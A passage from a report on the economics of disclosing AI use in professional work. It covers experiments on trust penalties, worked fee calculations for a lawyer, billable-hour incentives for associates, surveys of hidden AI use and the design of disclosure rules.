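| A firm, in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

The designer is the closest match to a lawyer or consultant, but nobody knows how a 20% fall in trust would affect pay. The client might pay the same and check the work more closely.

Disclosing AI use reduced trust even among people who knew AI well and used it often. It also reduced trust when the disclosure was softened to say that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output.

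Trust fell most when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running an AI detector. It also fell when the person admitted the use, but by less. Whether a professional is better off admitting it therefore depends on how likely they are to be caught.

Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, looked more closely at why disclosure can reduce trust. They asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who said she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether that was appropriate, and the other 54 (42%) had none. Those with concerns wrote that using AI this way was unusual, that she was "taking the easy route," or that it seemed insincere. In a second experiment, disclosure made the person's way of working seem less typical. She then came across as less committed and less authentic, and people trusted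 her less. A further experiment confirmed the pattern.

The team that made the original finding also ran these replications, but other researchers have found similar effects. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower if they believed that AI had written it or helped write it. Supervisors may react even more strongly. In an experiment described by Tangermann (2026) in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, they trusted employees 68% of the time without AI and 24% of the time with it.

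### When disclosure does less harm

Findings vary between studies partly depending on whether people are judging the work or the person who made it. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* found no reliable difference between ratings of creative work made with AI and work made with another human, but people thought less of the creators who had used AI, partly because those creators seemed to have put in less effort. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a similar result from a study of written content, in which readers trusted the text equally but considered its author less qualified.

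A study that measures only how people rate the work can miss damage to the author's reputation from disclosing AI use. That damage matters to a lawyer, because clients who can't assess a contract review choose the lawyer by reputation. Being well established may not protect her much. In research described by FIU News, established creators also lost standing when they used AI, even though people assumed they had relied on it less.

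The evidence from advertising is more mixed. In *Disclaimer! This content is AI-generated*, an experiment with 304 people, a disclosure made viewers think more about AI and about how the advertisement was trying to persuade them. The disclosure had both positive and negative effects on trust, according to a summary in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026). Wang and Liang cite research on short videos in which disclosure made people more willing to engage, particularly if they thought the AI was capable. Viewers of an advertisement or a short video aren't paying for someone's personal attention, so they may not feel that they lose anything when AI is used.

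The wording of a disclosure matters too, though the evidence conflicts. The best field evidence is from Kickstarter, a website where people fund projects before they exist. Since August 2023, Kickstarter has required creators to explain how they use AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared projects that used AI with other projects, before and after the rule. The AI projects lost 39.8% of their funding and 23.9% of their backers, so the remaining backers probably gave less each. The losses were larger for projects that relied more on AI. Specific and sincere explanations reduced the losses, while very enthusiastic ones increased them. Backers of an enthusiastic project suspected the creator of exaggerating what the AI could do.

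The study is more convincing than most because these backers were spending their own money. But opinion may have turned against AI projects in late 2023 for reasons other than the rule, and comparing them with projects that didn't use AI can't fully separate that change from the rule's effect.

More detail had the opposite effect on news readers. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a detailed disclosure of AI use reduced the trust of the 40 participants and made them check sources more often, while a one-line disclosure did not reduce trust. The sample is small, so the result is less reliable than the Kickstarter one, but both could be right. A backer needs to know whether the creator can deliver, and details about the creator's own part help with that. A newspaper reader who expected a reporter to write the article mostly learns from the details how much of the work AI did.

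The most promising disclosure for the lawyer is short and specific about her own contribution. She could write: "I used AI to compare the contract with your standard terms. I checked each clause it flagged and decided which changes to ask for." This gives the client a reason to credit her with the important decisions. It may not protect the client's trust, because Schilke and Reimann found that reassurance about human review was not enough. It also helps only if it is true, but a lawyer who hardly looked at the output has the same incentive to write it, and the client cannot easily tell the difference.

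### Professional clients may react differently

Most participants in these experiments were ordinary members of the public judging a stranger. A company that sends the same lawyer twenty contracts a year knows more about her, including how earlier contracts turned out. It also has its own lawyers, who probably use AI themselves. An experiment in Tang's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Legal Decision-Making* comes closer to the lawyer's situation. Its 356 participants read a legal case summary with one of four descriptions of AI's role, then valued the service. But 92% of them had no legal background, and Tang's summary of the experiment gives no results.

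Surveys of legal clients show interest in disclosure but don't measure what clients do after receiving it. Carvill's *The State of Client Trust in AI-Enabled Legal Services* reports that 83% of British consumers want law firms to be transparent about AI. Legal Futures' *Clients uncomfortable about widespread use of AI* reports on a survey of 642 law-firm clients. Most were comfortable with AI assisting in tasks such as research, but they were less comfortable with its use for case management and administration. Thomson Reuters found that corporate legal departments generally trust their outside lawyers to make the right decisions, but feel anything from mild concern to suspicion about firms' use of AI.

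People who say they want to be told about AI use may still pay less when they are told. But professionals can overestimate how much clients object to AI. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 78% of clients said they would allow freelancers to use AI, while 66% of freelancers thought they were allowed to, although the gap could be due to chance.

Some clients now want professionals to use AI because they expect it to lower the price, as consulting clients have been telling Accenture and the large accounting firms. With such a client, a lawyer risks more by admitting that she worked without AI than by disclosing that she used it.

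A price cut from such a client has a different reason behind it than the penalty in the experiments, even when the amounts match. If a client asks for $1,200 off because the review took four hours instead of ten, he wants a share of the saving, and may accept a smaller discount once the lawyer explains what the freed hours are worth to her. Another client might take off the same $1,200 because AI feels like cheating. He would do that even if the tool had saved no time, and he needs to hear what the lawyer contributed.

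### Whether to disclose or stay silent

Suppose, for illustration, that the client would pay 30% less after learning about the AI. On a $4,000 fee, disclosure then costs the lawyer $1,200. Suppose also that the client is worth $10,000 to her in future profit and would leave if someone else revealed the AI use. Silence costs her $10,000 multiplied by the chance of discovery, so disclosure pays once that chance passes 12%:

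break-even chance of discovery = cost of disclosure ÷ loss if discovered

This comparison leaves out the option of doing the review by hand, in which case she would have nothing to disclose. Under a flat fee, AI is worth $550 to a lawyer with time to spare and $2,350 to one with other clients waiting. The table adds that gain to the fee and subtracts the cost of disclosure or the expected cost of discovery.

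| Choice | Lawyer with time to spare | Lawyer with a queue |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| AI, silent, 2% chance of discovery | $4,350 | $6,150 |
| AI, silent, 8% chance | $3,750 | $5,550 |
| AI, silent, 15% chance | $3,050 | $4,850 |
| AI, disclosed, 30% penalty | $3,350 | $5,150 |
| AI, disclosed, 10% penalty | $4,150 | $5,950 |

With a 30% penalty, disclosure is never the best choice for the lawyer with time to spare. She prefers to use AI silently if the chance of discovery is below 5.5% and to work by hand if it is higher. If a client becomes better at detecting AI, the lawyer may therefore return to manual work instead of disclosing. As with a value price, disclosing AI use is better for her than working by hand only if the penalty is below about 14%.

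The lawyer with a queue gains enough from AI to cover the penalty, so for her 12% is the point where disclosure becomes the best choice. But she also loses less if a client leaves, because others are waiting to fill the time. If losing this client would cost her only $3,000, the break-even chance rises to 40%.

The assumption that every client would leave is probably too strong. In Carvill's survey, 56% said that a law firm's use of AI without their knowledge would affect their trust. Even if all of those clients left and the others stayed, the expected loss would fall to $5,600 and the break-even chance would rise to 21%. For a client worth $40,000, the break-even chance falls to 3% if we still assume that every client would leave, so the case for disclosure is strongest with the most valuable clients.

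Much also depends on whether the client takes the discount once or every time. Suppose the lawyer expects to do ten more reviews, with a 3% chance of discovery on each, and losing the client would cost $10,000 whenever it happened. The chance that the client finds out at some point is about 26%, so the expected loss from hiding the AI use is about $2,600. A single $1,200 discount is cheaper than that. But if the client takes 30% off all ten reviews, disclosure costs $12,000, which is more than the client is worth. Experiments that record one reaction to one disclosure can't show whether clients are more likely to take the discount once or every time.

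She can do better by proposing the discount herself. If she offers the review for $3,700, explains that she will use AI and the client accepts, disclosure costs her $300. She is then better off disclosing than staying silent if the chance of discovery is above 3%, and she earns $250 more than she would from manual work, even if she has time to spare. The lower price may also make it easier for the client to accept her use of AI. The plan fails if the client treats the $3,700 as an opening bid and asks for another 30% off.

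The chance that a client will discover AI use in a single routine review may well be low. Clio, a legal software company, surveyed Britain and Ireland in 2026 and found that 89% of legal professionals used AI, while only 7% of clients remembered their lawyer telling them about it, the Law Gazette reports. Yet 81% of firms said they disclosed AI use at least occasionally, according to Legal Cheek's *Lawyers embracing AI but leaving clients in the dark* (2026). Both can be true if firms disclose rarely or put the information where clients don't notice it. A lawyer who mentions AI only deep in an engagement letter probably faces no penalty at first, but a client who discovers the AI use later may feel just as deceived as if the lawyer had said nothing.

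The calculation also leaves out any duty to disclose. A low chance of discovery doesn't excuse a lawyer who fails to disclose her use of AI when a client's contract or a professional rule requires it, or who gives a false answer when a client asks.

### When everyone is assumed to use AI

Clients may soon assume that all their lawyers use AI. Amyote (2026), in *Beyond "We Use AI"*, tells law firms that clients already assume this. The same assumption would often be wrong about American workers in general. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, report that 55% did not use AI for their jobs even once a month in the summer of 2026. It is a better guess for lawyers, given Clio's figure of 89%, but a lawyer who uses AI for some work may not have used it on a particular contract.

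A client who suspects that a lawyer used AI may reduce her fee before she says anything. Suppose the client takes 30% off her $4,000 fee if certain that she used it, and a proportionate amount if unsure. A client who thinks there is a 45% chance pays her $3,460 if she says nothing and $2,800 if she discloses. Disclosure therefore costs her $660, compared with $1,200 if the client suspected nothing. At 89%, it costs her $132, and at 100% it costs her nothing, because the client has already taken the full discount.

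Discovery also does less damage when it confirms what the client already believed. If the loss from discovery shrinks as fast as the cost of disclosure, the break-even chance of discovery stays at 12%, but much less money is at stake. If clients still resent the silence, the loss shrinks more slowly, and disclosure becomes the better choice at a lower chance of discovery.

The biggest change is for the lawyer who works by hand, because a client who suspects AI penalizes her even though she didn't use it. Using AI openly is worth $3,350 to a lawyer with time to spare. Working by hand is worth less than that once the client thinks there is more than a 54% chance that she used AI, unless she can prove she didn't. Widespread suspicion could therefore lead lawyers to stop underusing AI, even if clients never stop penalizing it.

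The penalty might also fade. In Schilke and Reimann's explanation, trust begins to fall because AI use seems unusual, and it will seem less unusual as more people work that way. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research on the "Replicant Effect," in which readers distrusted AI-written content when they believed only some of what they saw came from AI. But the paper also notes that disclosure reduced trust in Schilke and Reimann's experiments even among people who already suspected AI use. In a University of Arizona article, the two researchers say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

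For now, professionals who avoid AI will want to prove that they do. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) examines 75,777 conversations on an Indian crisis helpline where human counselors worked without AI. The share of conversations in which clients suspected AI rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025, often after the counselor had repeated a phrase or failed to answer a question directly. When counselors assured these clients that they were talking to a human, 55% became less suspicious. When counselors changed the subject, about half of the clients kept pressing, ended the conversation or became frustrated. A lawyer can similarly assure a client that she read the whole contract herself, but a lawyer who used AI can say the same, so the assurance will be worth an extra $1,200 only to clients who can check it.

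## Getting staff inside a firm to use AI and say so

A fee that rewards a firm for speed may do nothing for the employee who could work faster with AI. A solo lawyer chooses her tools, agrees on the fee with her client and keeps what she earns. In a firm, a partner usually agrees on the fee, while an employee with a salary, a manager and often a billable target decides whether to use AI on the job.

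### Why a flat fee may not change what an associate does

Suppose a partner agrees to review supply contracts for a flat $3,700 each and gives fifty of them to one associate over a year. She earns a $15,000 bonus if she reaches her target of 1,900 hours. All her work for the year, including the reviews, would take 1,950 hours without AI. If she uses AI on every review, she saves 300 hours, records 1,650 and loses the bonus. She can use it on at most eight reviews and still reach her target.

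So she has a reason to do the other 42 by hand. Using the solo lawyer's numbers, the firm gives up $550 on each, or $23,100. The client pays $3,700 either way, so has no reason to complain.

If the partners have another 250 hours of work for the associate, she can use AI on all fifty reviews and still earn the bonus. But she mostly depends on partners for work, whereas a solo lawyer can spend a quiet week looking for clients. She may also fear that the firm will raise her target once it sees how much she can finish, which is known as the ratchet effect.

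She could instead use AI and record ten hours for each review. On a flat-fee job this doesn't raise the client's price, but the firm will believe each review takes ten hours and may quote too much for the next batch. On an hourly job, the same false entry inflates the client's bill, and the partner who sends it may not know. Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025) warn in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* that a consulting manager who doesn't know about the AI may pass wrong information about costs to partners and clients.

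Promotion can have the same effect without any target. The economists Renée Landers, James Rebitzer and Lowell Taylor argued in 1996 that law firms use long hours to choose future partners. Partners share profits, so they want colleagues who will work hard unsupervised, and recorded hours are one of the few signs of this that they can see. Suppose two associates finish the same hundred reviews, one in 1,000 hours by hand and the other in 400 with AI. A promotion committee that compares time records will think the first is more committed. Competition for promotion rewards every extra recorded hour, whereas a target stops mattering once an associate reaches it.

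### Whether a manager can tell

Yang and colleagues tested what managers at a major consulting firm notice. The managers were mid-level staff in legal, audit and advisory roles who had come for training on generative AI. The researchers hired two master's students as junior analysts to write research briefs for four invented clients, like those a consulting firm prepares when pitching for a project. The analysts wrote each brief without AI, then revised it with an early version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5).

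The managers sat in two rooms. Each rated both versions of at least one brief and guessed how many hours each version had taken. Only those in one room learned which version involved AI. Of the 130 managers in the training, 92 completed the experiment.

Managers who weren't told whether the analysts had used AI could not tell the versions apart. 78% believed AI had been used for the assisted briefs, and 73% believed the same about the unassisted ones, so an analyst who avoided AI would have received almost no credit for it. Labels helped, but 44% of the managers whom the researchers told that a brief was written without AI still thought AI had been used. These managers had never met the analysts and might have believed a colleague they trusted. Current models write far better than GPT-3.5, so unlabeled AI work has probably not become easier to spot.

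Without labels, the AI-assisted briefs scored 0.39 points higher on a seven-point scale. With labels, the advantage shrank to 0.17 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The drop was not itself statistically significant, so the evidence that disclosure removes the reward for better work is weaker than it looks, although an analyst could reasonably draw that conclusion. The higher score may not be due entirely to the software either, because the analysts had worked on the AI-assisted briefs twice, and a second round of editing by hand might also have improved them.

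The result for hours is firmer. Once managers knew about the AI, they guessed that the assisted brief had taken about 27% fewer hours than the unassisted one. It had actually taken longer, because its total included the work on both the first version and the revision. Managers had good reason to expect AI to save time, and they were wrong only because of the study's unusual design. But their guesses would be a poor basis for pay. The average guess across all briefs was almost sixteen hours, partly because a few managers guessed very high, while an unassisted brief took roughly four.

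A similar discount could hurt the associate on a hard contract. If she spends ten hours on it and says she used AI, a manager who discounts her effort by 27% will credit her with just over seven. She could show him her time record, but he may wonder what she was doing for the other three hours.

Managers who worried most about errors and leaked client information were less willing to let analysts use AI when its use was not labeled, but this worry made almost no difference when it was. Disclosure may therefore help a firm to permit AI, though the junior employee bears most of the disadvantage.

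### What people do when an evaluator can see

The managers in that experiment judged finished work, so the experiment could not show whether analysts would use AI less if they expected to be judged for using it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested this on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. In July 2025 he hired 450 American workers to sort fifty blurred images into categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each image, they chose an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 85% of the time, and could then keep their answer or switch to the AI's.

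Every worker earned $10. About 30% would be invited back to do the task again for $20, partly on the advice of a human resources specialist. Almog told one group that the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct, and told the others that she would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everybody knew she was supposed to pick the people likely to be most accurate at the same task, with the same AI.

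Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the specialist couldn't see their AI use and 26.2% when she could. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when she could see it. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better, and the workers were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly canceled 14% of the switches made by workers whose AI use was private, those workers gained about as little from the AI as the workers whose use was visible.

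He describes the worker's decision as a cutoff. She should switch whenever she is less sure of her own answer than this:

cutoff = chance that the AI is right − penalty she expects for relying on it

Without a penalty for switching, she should switch to the AI's answer whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own. If she expects each switch to bring a penalty as bad for her as losing ten points of accuracy, the cutoff drops to 75%, and she keeps an answer she is 80% sure of even though the AI is more likely to be right.

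The fear of a penalty was realistic. Almog rehired some of the workers and had 93 of them score other workers' records, with extra pay that depended on how accurate their chosen partners were. They still took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on AI, which is a penalty of 36 points in the formula, while each percentage point of accuracy added about one point. A worker would get the best score from these evaluators by switching only when she was less than 49% sure of her own answer, even though she would then make many avoidable mistakes.

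Reassuring workers did not help. Almog told one group that the specialist already knew all candidates had strong records on Upwork, but they avoided the AI as much as the others whose use was visible. Some explained that the praise had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by relying on AI less. Their main fear seems to have been looking unsure of their own judgment, rather than lazy. When workers could add a sentence about themselves to their public feedback, 12% chose one about confidence in their own judgment. This rose to 26% when they thought the feedback would also reveal their AI use.

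Pay in the experiment was fixed, so nobody lost money by working faster. The AI didn't make the job faster anyway, since workers had to answer before seeing its recommendation. Hourly pay and billable targets therefore can't explain the result, which shows that concern about reputation can cause underuse by itself. A firm that abolished hourly fees and targets might still find its staff ignoring good advice from AI when a manager is watching. The experiment provides little evidence about billing, including how much a target would add to the underuse. The chance of being rehired is more like the prospect of promotion than a bonus for hours, and the stakes were tiny compared with a partnership.

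The effect was also moderate, since workers still used the AI in most cases where they otherwise would have. An associate who knows her partner well may worry less than a freelancer on a half-hour job. But Almog removed much of the usual uncertainty by telling workers exactly what the specialist should reward, and few associates know that much about how a promotion committee decides.

### Whether colleagues really think less of AI users

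As well as the AI pay penalty, staff face managers' opinions of their character and ability, which can decide who gets the next assignment. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants that compared the judgments people expect with those they receive.

*People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments on how people judge AI use at work. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to tell anyone. In the second, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than either other group,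 so getting help does not by itself explain the lower ratings.

In a hiring experiment, participants acting as managers chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did, and earned more if their choice performed well. Managers who didn't use AI tended to hire nonusers, while frequent users preferred candidates who used it daily. In the last experiment, participants still penalized AI users when the job was handwriting notes, but not when it clearly suited AI, such as writing personalized emails, where they thought AI users were slightly better for the job.

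These were first impressions of strangers. Reif told Dolan that the effect may be weaker when the evaluator already knows the employee, and that the studies don't show what happens when someone with a long reputation for hard work starts using AI. Other experiments show that people in the same trade also judge each other this way. In *Research: The hidden penalty of using AI at work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed engineers identical code and found that they rated its author's competence 9% lower if they believed AI had helped. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. Reif and her coauthors found no such differences, so it isn't clear whether disclosure is harder on some staff than on others.

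Staff who say they use AI may lose coworkers' help as well as a manager's good opinion. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that coworkers were less willing to help a colleague they saw as dependent on AI. A junior associate who learns mostly by asking colleagues could lose more from that than from a slightly lower rating.

### How many employees hide it

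Deloitte's survey, the most recent large one, covered 25,000 British workers between May 7 and June 10, 2026. Almost a third used generative AI without their employer knowing, according to Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. Most of the hidden use therefore probably didn't involve tools that workers knew were off limits.

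Many seem to be protecting their jobs. In the same survey, 63% worried that their manager might think AI could do their work. An associate who tells a partner that a ten-hour review now takes four hours may worry that the partner will need fewer associates next year. Others had no instructions, since half of those who used AI had received no formal guidance or training.

Earlier surveys give both similar and much higher figures, depending on the question. *Third of workers coy about revealing their use of AI, says survey* (Booth, 2025) reports that 33% of more than 1,500 British workers did not discuss their AI use with their bosses. Briefly's *Researchers asked almost 50,000 people how they use AI* reports that 57% of employees in a global survey of 48,340 people by KPMG and the University of Melbourne admitted to hiding AI use and presenting its output as their own. That question counts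 anyone who has done it even once. All these figures may be too low, because people also hide AI use from researchers. Almog cites a study in which students underreported their use even in a survey with nothing at stake.

Some staff hide their use of AI for reasons other than fear. EMARKETER's *AI at work* covers a 2025 survey by the software company Ivanti, in which 36% of those who kept quiet about AI said they liked having a "secret advantage," and 27% didn't want people to question their abilities. Reassurance might win over the second group, but the first would need a share of the time they save, since they would lose their advantage by being open.

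Some staff hide that they avoid AI. In Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026), 26% said they had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team. This marketing survey is weak evidence for the exact number, but it suggests that managers can't assume employees who say nothing about AI are using it. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that other employees lie to exaggerate how much AI has helped them, and that some feel pressure to use it even when it slows them down.

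None of these surveys shows how many people put false hours on a time sheet. They cover all kinds of workers, most of whom have no billable target, and an employee can hide AI use while recording her time accurately.

### Giving credit for time spent on AI

The simplest fix is to count some hours other than client work toward the target. In 2025 Ropes & Gray, a large American law firm, announced a pilot that let first-year associates count up to about 400 hours of AI training and experimentation toward a 1,900-hour requirement. Under such a policy, the associate with fifty reviews could use AI on all of them, put 250 of the 300 hours she saved into training, and reach her target exactly.

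The firm could also credit the hours that AI saves by adding six hours to the four the associate worked on each flat-fee review. The table compares these rules for an associate with no other work to fill her time.

| What counts toward the 1,900 hours | All 50 reviews by hand | AI on all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Client hours only | 1,950, bonus | 1,650, no bonus |
| Client hours plus up to 400 hours of training | 1,950, bonus | 1,900 after 250 hours of training, bonus |
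| Client hours plus half the hours saved | 1,950, bonus | 1,800, no bonus |
| Client hours plus all the hours saved | 1,950, bonus | 1,950, bonus |

Half credit isn't enough for her, because she needs credit for at least 83% of the hours saved to reach the target. A firm could also cut the target to 1,650 hours, which would let her use AI on every review. But the firm would then pay the same bonus to a colleague who did 300 fewer hours of work by hand, and the lower target wouldn't help anyone whose promotion depends on having more hours than other associates.

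Training credit has the strongest evidence behind it, though only for part of what it is meant to do. In Chen and Bao's experiment, about ten minutes of training led more law students to use AI. Those students had no billable target, so the result suggests that training helps people who don't know how to use the tool, not people who avoid it to protect their hours. The training was also far shorter than the 400 hours covered by the credit. After the first few dozen hours, the credit's main value may be that it gives associates something to do with the time they save. It stops working when they run out of useful things to learn, or when the pilot ends and the target is still 1,900 hours.

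Credit for hours saved lasts longer but is harder to design. If the firm credits ten hours for every finished review, however long it took, an associate who skips the one-hour check of the AI's output gets the same ten hours for less work. If it adds a fixed six hours to whatever she records, she loses an hour of credit by skipping the check, which is a better incentive. But she could work by hand for ten hours, claim to have used AI and get credit for sixteen. The firm can prevent that by capping the total at ten or looking at the software's logs.

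Whatever the formula, the firm has to keep credited hours separate from worked hours. Otherwise associates may have to enter false hours, as the estate-planning lawyer in the New Jersey example did. If the time sheet has one column for the client and another for the associate's target, she can record four hours worked for the client and ten credited toward her target without deceiving anyone.

### Changing what managers reward

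Credits address the hours but not staff's fear of looking less capable. Yang and colleagues sensibly recommend that firms acknowledge work done with AI without discounting the effort behind it. But a memo telling managers to value AI-assisted work may not work either, since the Upwork workers didn't respond to reassurance about their record.

Some firms have tried rewarding staff for using AI. Shoosmiths, a British law firm, said in 2025 that it would put £1 million into a bonus pool if staff entered a million prompts into Microsoft's Copilot over the year. The target shows staff that the firm approves of AI, and because everybody shares the pool, one person has little to gain from typing pointless prompts. An individual quota would be riskier, since an associate could raise her own count without doing better work. Hale's report suggests that staff under pressure to look enthusiastic will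 exaggerate. Prompt counts also reward using AI where it wastes time, so, like billable hours, they are a bad measure of work.

Choosing who judges the work looks more promising. In the experiments by Reif and her coauthors, the managers who preferred candidates who used AI were those who often used it themselves. Yang and colleagues found that experienced managers who didn't discount the analysts' effort rated openly AI-assisted briefs higher than unassisted ones. But the second finding rests on only 58 ratings, and neither study assigned that experience at random, so people who already liked AI may have used it more. Almog's results are another reason not to expect too much, since his evaluators penalized AI use even though they had all just done the same job with the same AI.

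When assigning work, a partner can avoid some of the problem by telling the associate to use AI. The associate then doesn't have to confess to using it, and Reif's last experiment suggests that people object less when AI plainly suits the task. The partner should also say what the associate is expected to contribute, such as checking each flagged clause and deciding which ones matter. The associate can then show the judgment that the Upwork workers feared they would seem to lack.

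Firms can also limit who sees the details of AI use. A partner responsible for a contract review needs to know that AI was involved and who checked its output, but a promotion committee doesn't need a ranking of associates by number of prompts. Almog suggests making individual choices less visible as one way to reduce underuse. It would be more useful for the committee to see how many reviews each associate finished and how many errors a second lawyer found when redoing a sample. A partner is better able than a client to judge this evidence, and an associate who finished a hundred sound reviews in 400 hours would look at least as good as one who needed 1,000.

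## Writing a disclosure rule and checking that it is kept

Even after a firm's staff admit to using AI, the firm has to decide what to tell the client. Without a rule, the client depends on someone volunteering the information. If nobody does, the client has to guess whether AI was used.

### What clients infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that sellers may reveal what they know even when no law requires it. Suppose five lawyers each quote $4,000 for a contract review, and AI does 0% of the drafting for the first, 25% for the second, then 50%, 75% and 100%. The client takes $12 off the fee for each percentage point of drafting done by AI, so a lawyer who leaves all of it to AI loses $1,200. Each lawyer can prove her percentage at no cost.

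If all five lawyers stay silent, the client assumes that each left the average share of the work, 50%, to AI and pays each of them $3,400. The lawyers at 0% and 25% can earn more by proving their figures, so they do. The other three average 75%, which would bring them $3,100 each, so the lawyer at 50% discloses to get $3,400. The last two average 87.5%, which would bring them $2,950 each, so the lawyer at 75% discloses to get $3,100. Only the lawyer who left everything to AI gains nothing by disclosing, so the client can infer her figure from her silence. Economists call this process unraveling.

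Voluntary disclosure depends on clients treating silence as a bad sign. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people do this in a laboratory experiment published in 2021. One participant saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more for a high one. Participants with low numbers often stayed silent, although in theory everyone with a number above 1 should reveal it. They earned more by staying silent because the guessers were not suspicious enough. Guessers became more suspicious when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing. A client who buys contract reviews seldom finds out how the lawyer did them, so she has little chance to learn in this way.

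Unraveling also depends on proof, because a lawyer who left everything to AI can claim 0% AI use as easily as one who worked by hand. If the client can't tell them apart, he has no reason to believe the claim, and the honest lawyer can't start the unraveling. A disclosure rule does not fix this by itself, since a lawyer willing to lie to her client can also break the rule.

### What freelancers and their clients expect

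Freelancers on online platforms have to work out AI disclosure for themselves. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, researchers interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed 100 freelancers and 145 clients. Finally, they showed the clients' AI policies to another 100 freelancers and asked what each policy allowed.

About 79% of freelancers used AI in their work, and 81% of clients encouraged it for at least some tasks. The 41 interviewees had five ways of handling disclosure:

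| Practice | Freelancers |
|---|---|
| Disclose only if the client asks | 16 (39%) |
| Disclose, but stress that AI only helped | 9 (22%) |
| Decide project by project | 8 (20%) |
| Disclose at the start | 5 (12%) |
| Never disclose | 3 (7%) |

Most of those who kept quiet did so because they thought AI was so common that mentioning it would be awkward, like telling a boss which program they use for email, not because they feared the client's reaction.

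In the surveys, 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would. Disclosure seemed unnecessary to 53.8% of freelancers and 40.7% of clients. Still, roughly three in four clients did not expect to hear about AI unless they asked, so a rule requiring notice of every use would give most clients more disclosure than they wanted.

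Freelancers and clients misunderstood each other when neither mentioned AI. Nearly two-thirds of freelancers believed that clients could usually spot AI in finished work, and one took a client's failure to object as a "silent 'yes'." Clients were much less sure they could, rating their confidence at 3.11 out of 5. A client who sees nothing unusual may therefore assume that nobody used AI, while the freelancer assumes that the client knows and approves.

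Freelancers also took low pay, large volumes and short deadlines as permission to use AI. One said that a client who wanted 500 Excel tasks by the following Wednesday had given "a clear green light for AI."

Written policies helped less than clients might hope. Freelancers said they would follow the policies but often misunderstood them. They thought strict policies allowed more AI use than the client intended, and permissive ones less. Much of the confusion came from phrases like "minor tasks." Freelancers thought drafting an email was minor, but clients considered it major if it was going to a customer. Some policies that banned AI still allowed it for administrative work, and others told freelancers to use "common sense."

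Bans made freelancers more inclined to stay silent about using AI. Clients who banned AI generally expected freelancers who used it anyway to admit it, but freelancers reasoned that an admission would only prove they had broken the rule. When a policy allowed AI for some tasks, about half of the freelancers thought they still had to report using it, although most clients with such policies didn't need them to. Freelancers would therefore be more likely to disclose AI use to clients who allowed it than to clients who banned it and expected to be told.

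These answers describe what people say they would do, and a freelancer with a deadline may behave differently. But each freelancer in the last survey judged one policy of each kind, so the difference between bans and permissive policies isn't due to different people judging them. Freelancers who had already worked under a client's AI policy understood new ones better, which suggests that some of the confusion will fade.

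### Choosing what triggers disclosure

A rule can require disclosure of any AI use, of material use, or of use that affects the fee. The table applies each version to ways a lawyer might use AI during one contract review.

| Use of AI | Any use | Material use | Affects the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling | Yes | No | No |
| Comparing the contract with standard terms, which cuts ten hours to four | Yes | Yes | Yes |
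| Rechecking a manual review, which adds half an hour | Yes | Unclear | Only under hourly billing |
| Suggesting what to concede in negotiations, which saves no time | Yes | Yes | No |

The any-use trigger is hard to apply, although it looks the simplest. American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI in court filings, some banning it and others requiring disclosure. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who work in public defense. One called such disclosure orders "vague and unenforceable" because nobody agrees on whether generative AI includes autocorrect. A client who received a notice for every corrected spelling mistake would probably stop reading the notices.

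A fee trigger is easier to apply but doesn't cover the negotiating advice, which the client may care about more than anything else in the table. A material-use trigger covers that advice, but "material" is open to the same disagreements that freelancers had over "minor tasks". It is probably best to require disclosure for a short list of tasks and for any other use that changes the fee.

The rule must also specify how much detail the client gets. The researchers who studied freelancers propose a "disclosure ladder," with no notice for minor uses, a brief note when AI supports the work, a summary of the process when it contributes substantially, and advance approval or an audit when it does the whole job. They also suggest a numerical threshold, such as a set share of the finished work. That share would be hard to measure in a contract review, because a lawyer may rewrite every sentence of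 an AI draft but keep all its ideas. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether more detail increases or reduces trust, so a rule should focus on information the client can act on: what AI did, who checked it and where the client's documents went.

### When to disclose and whether the price can change

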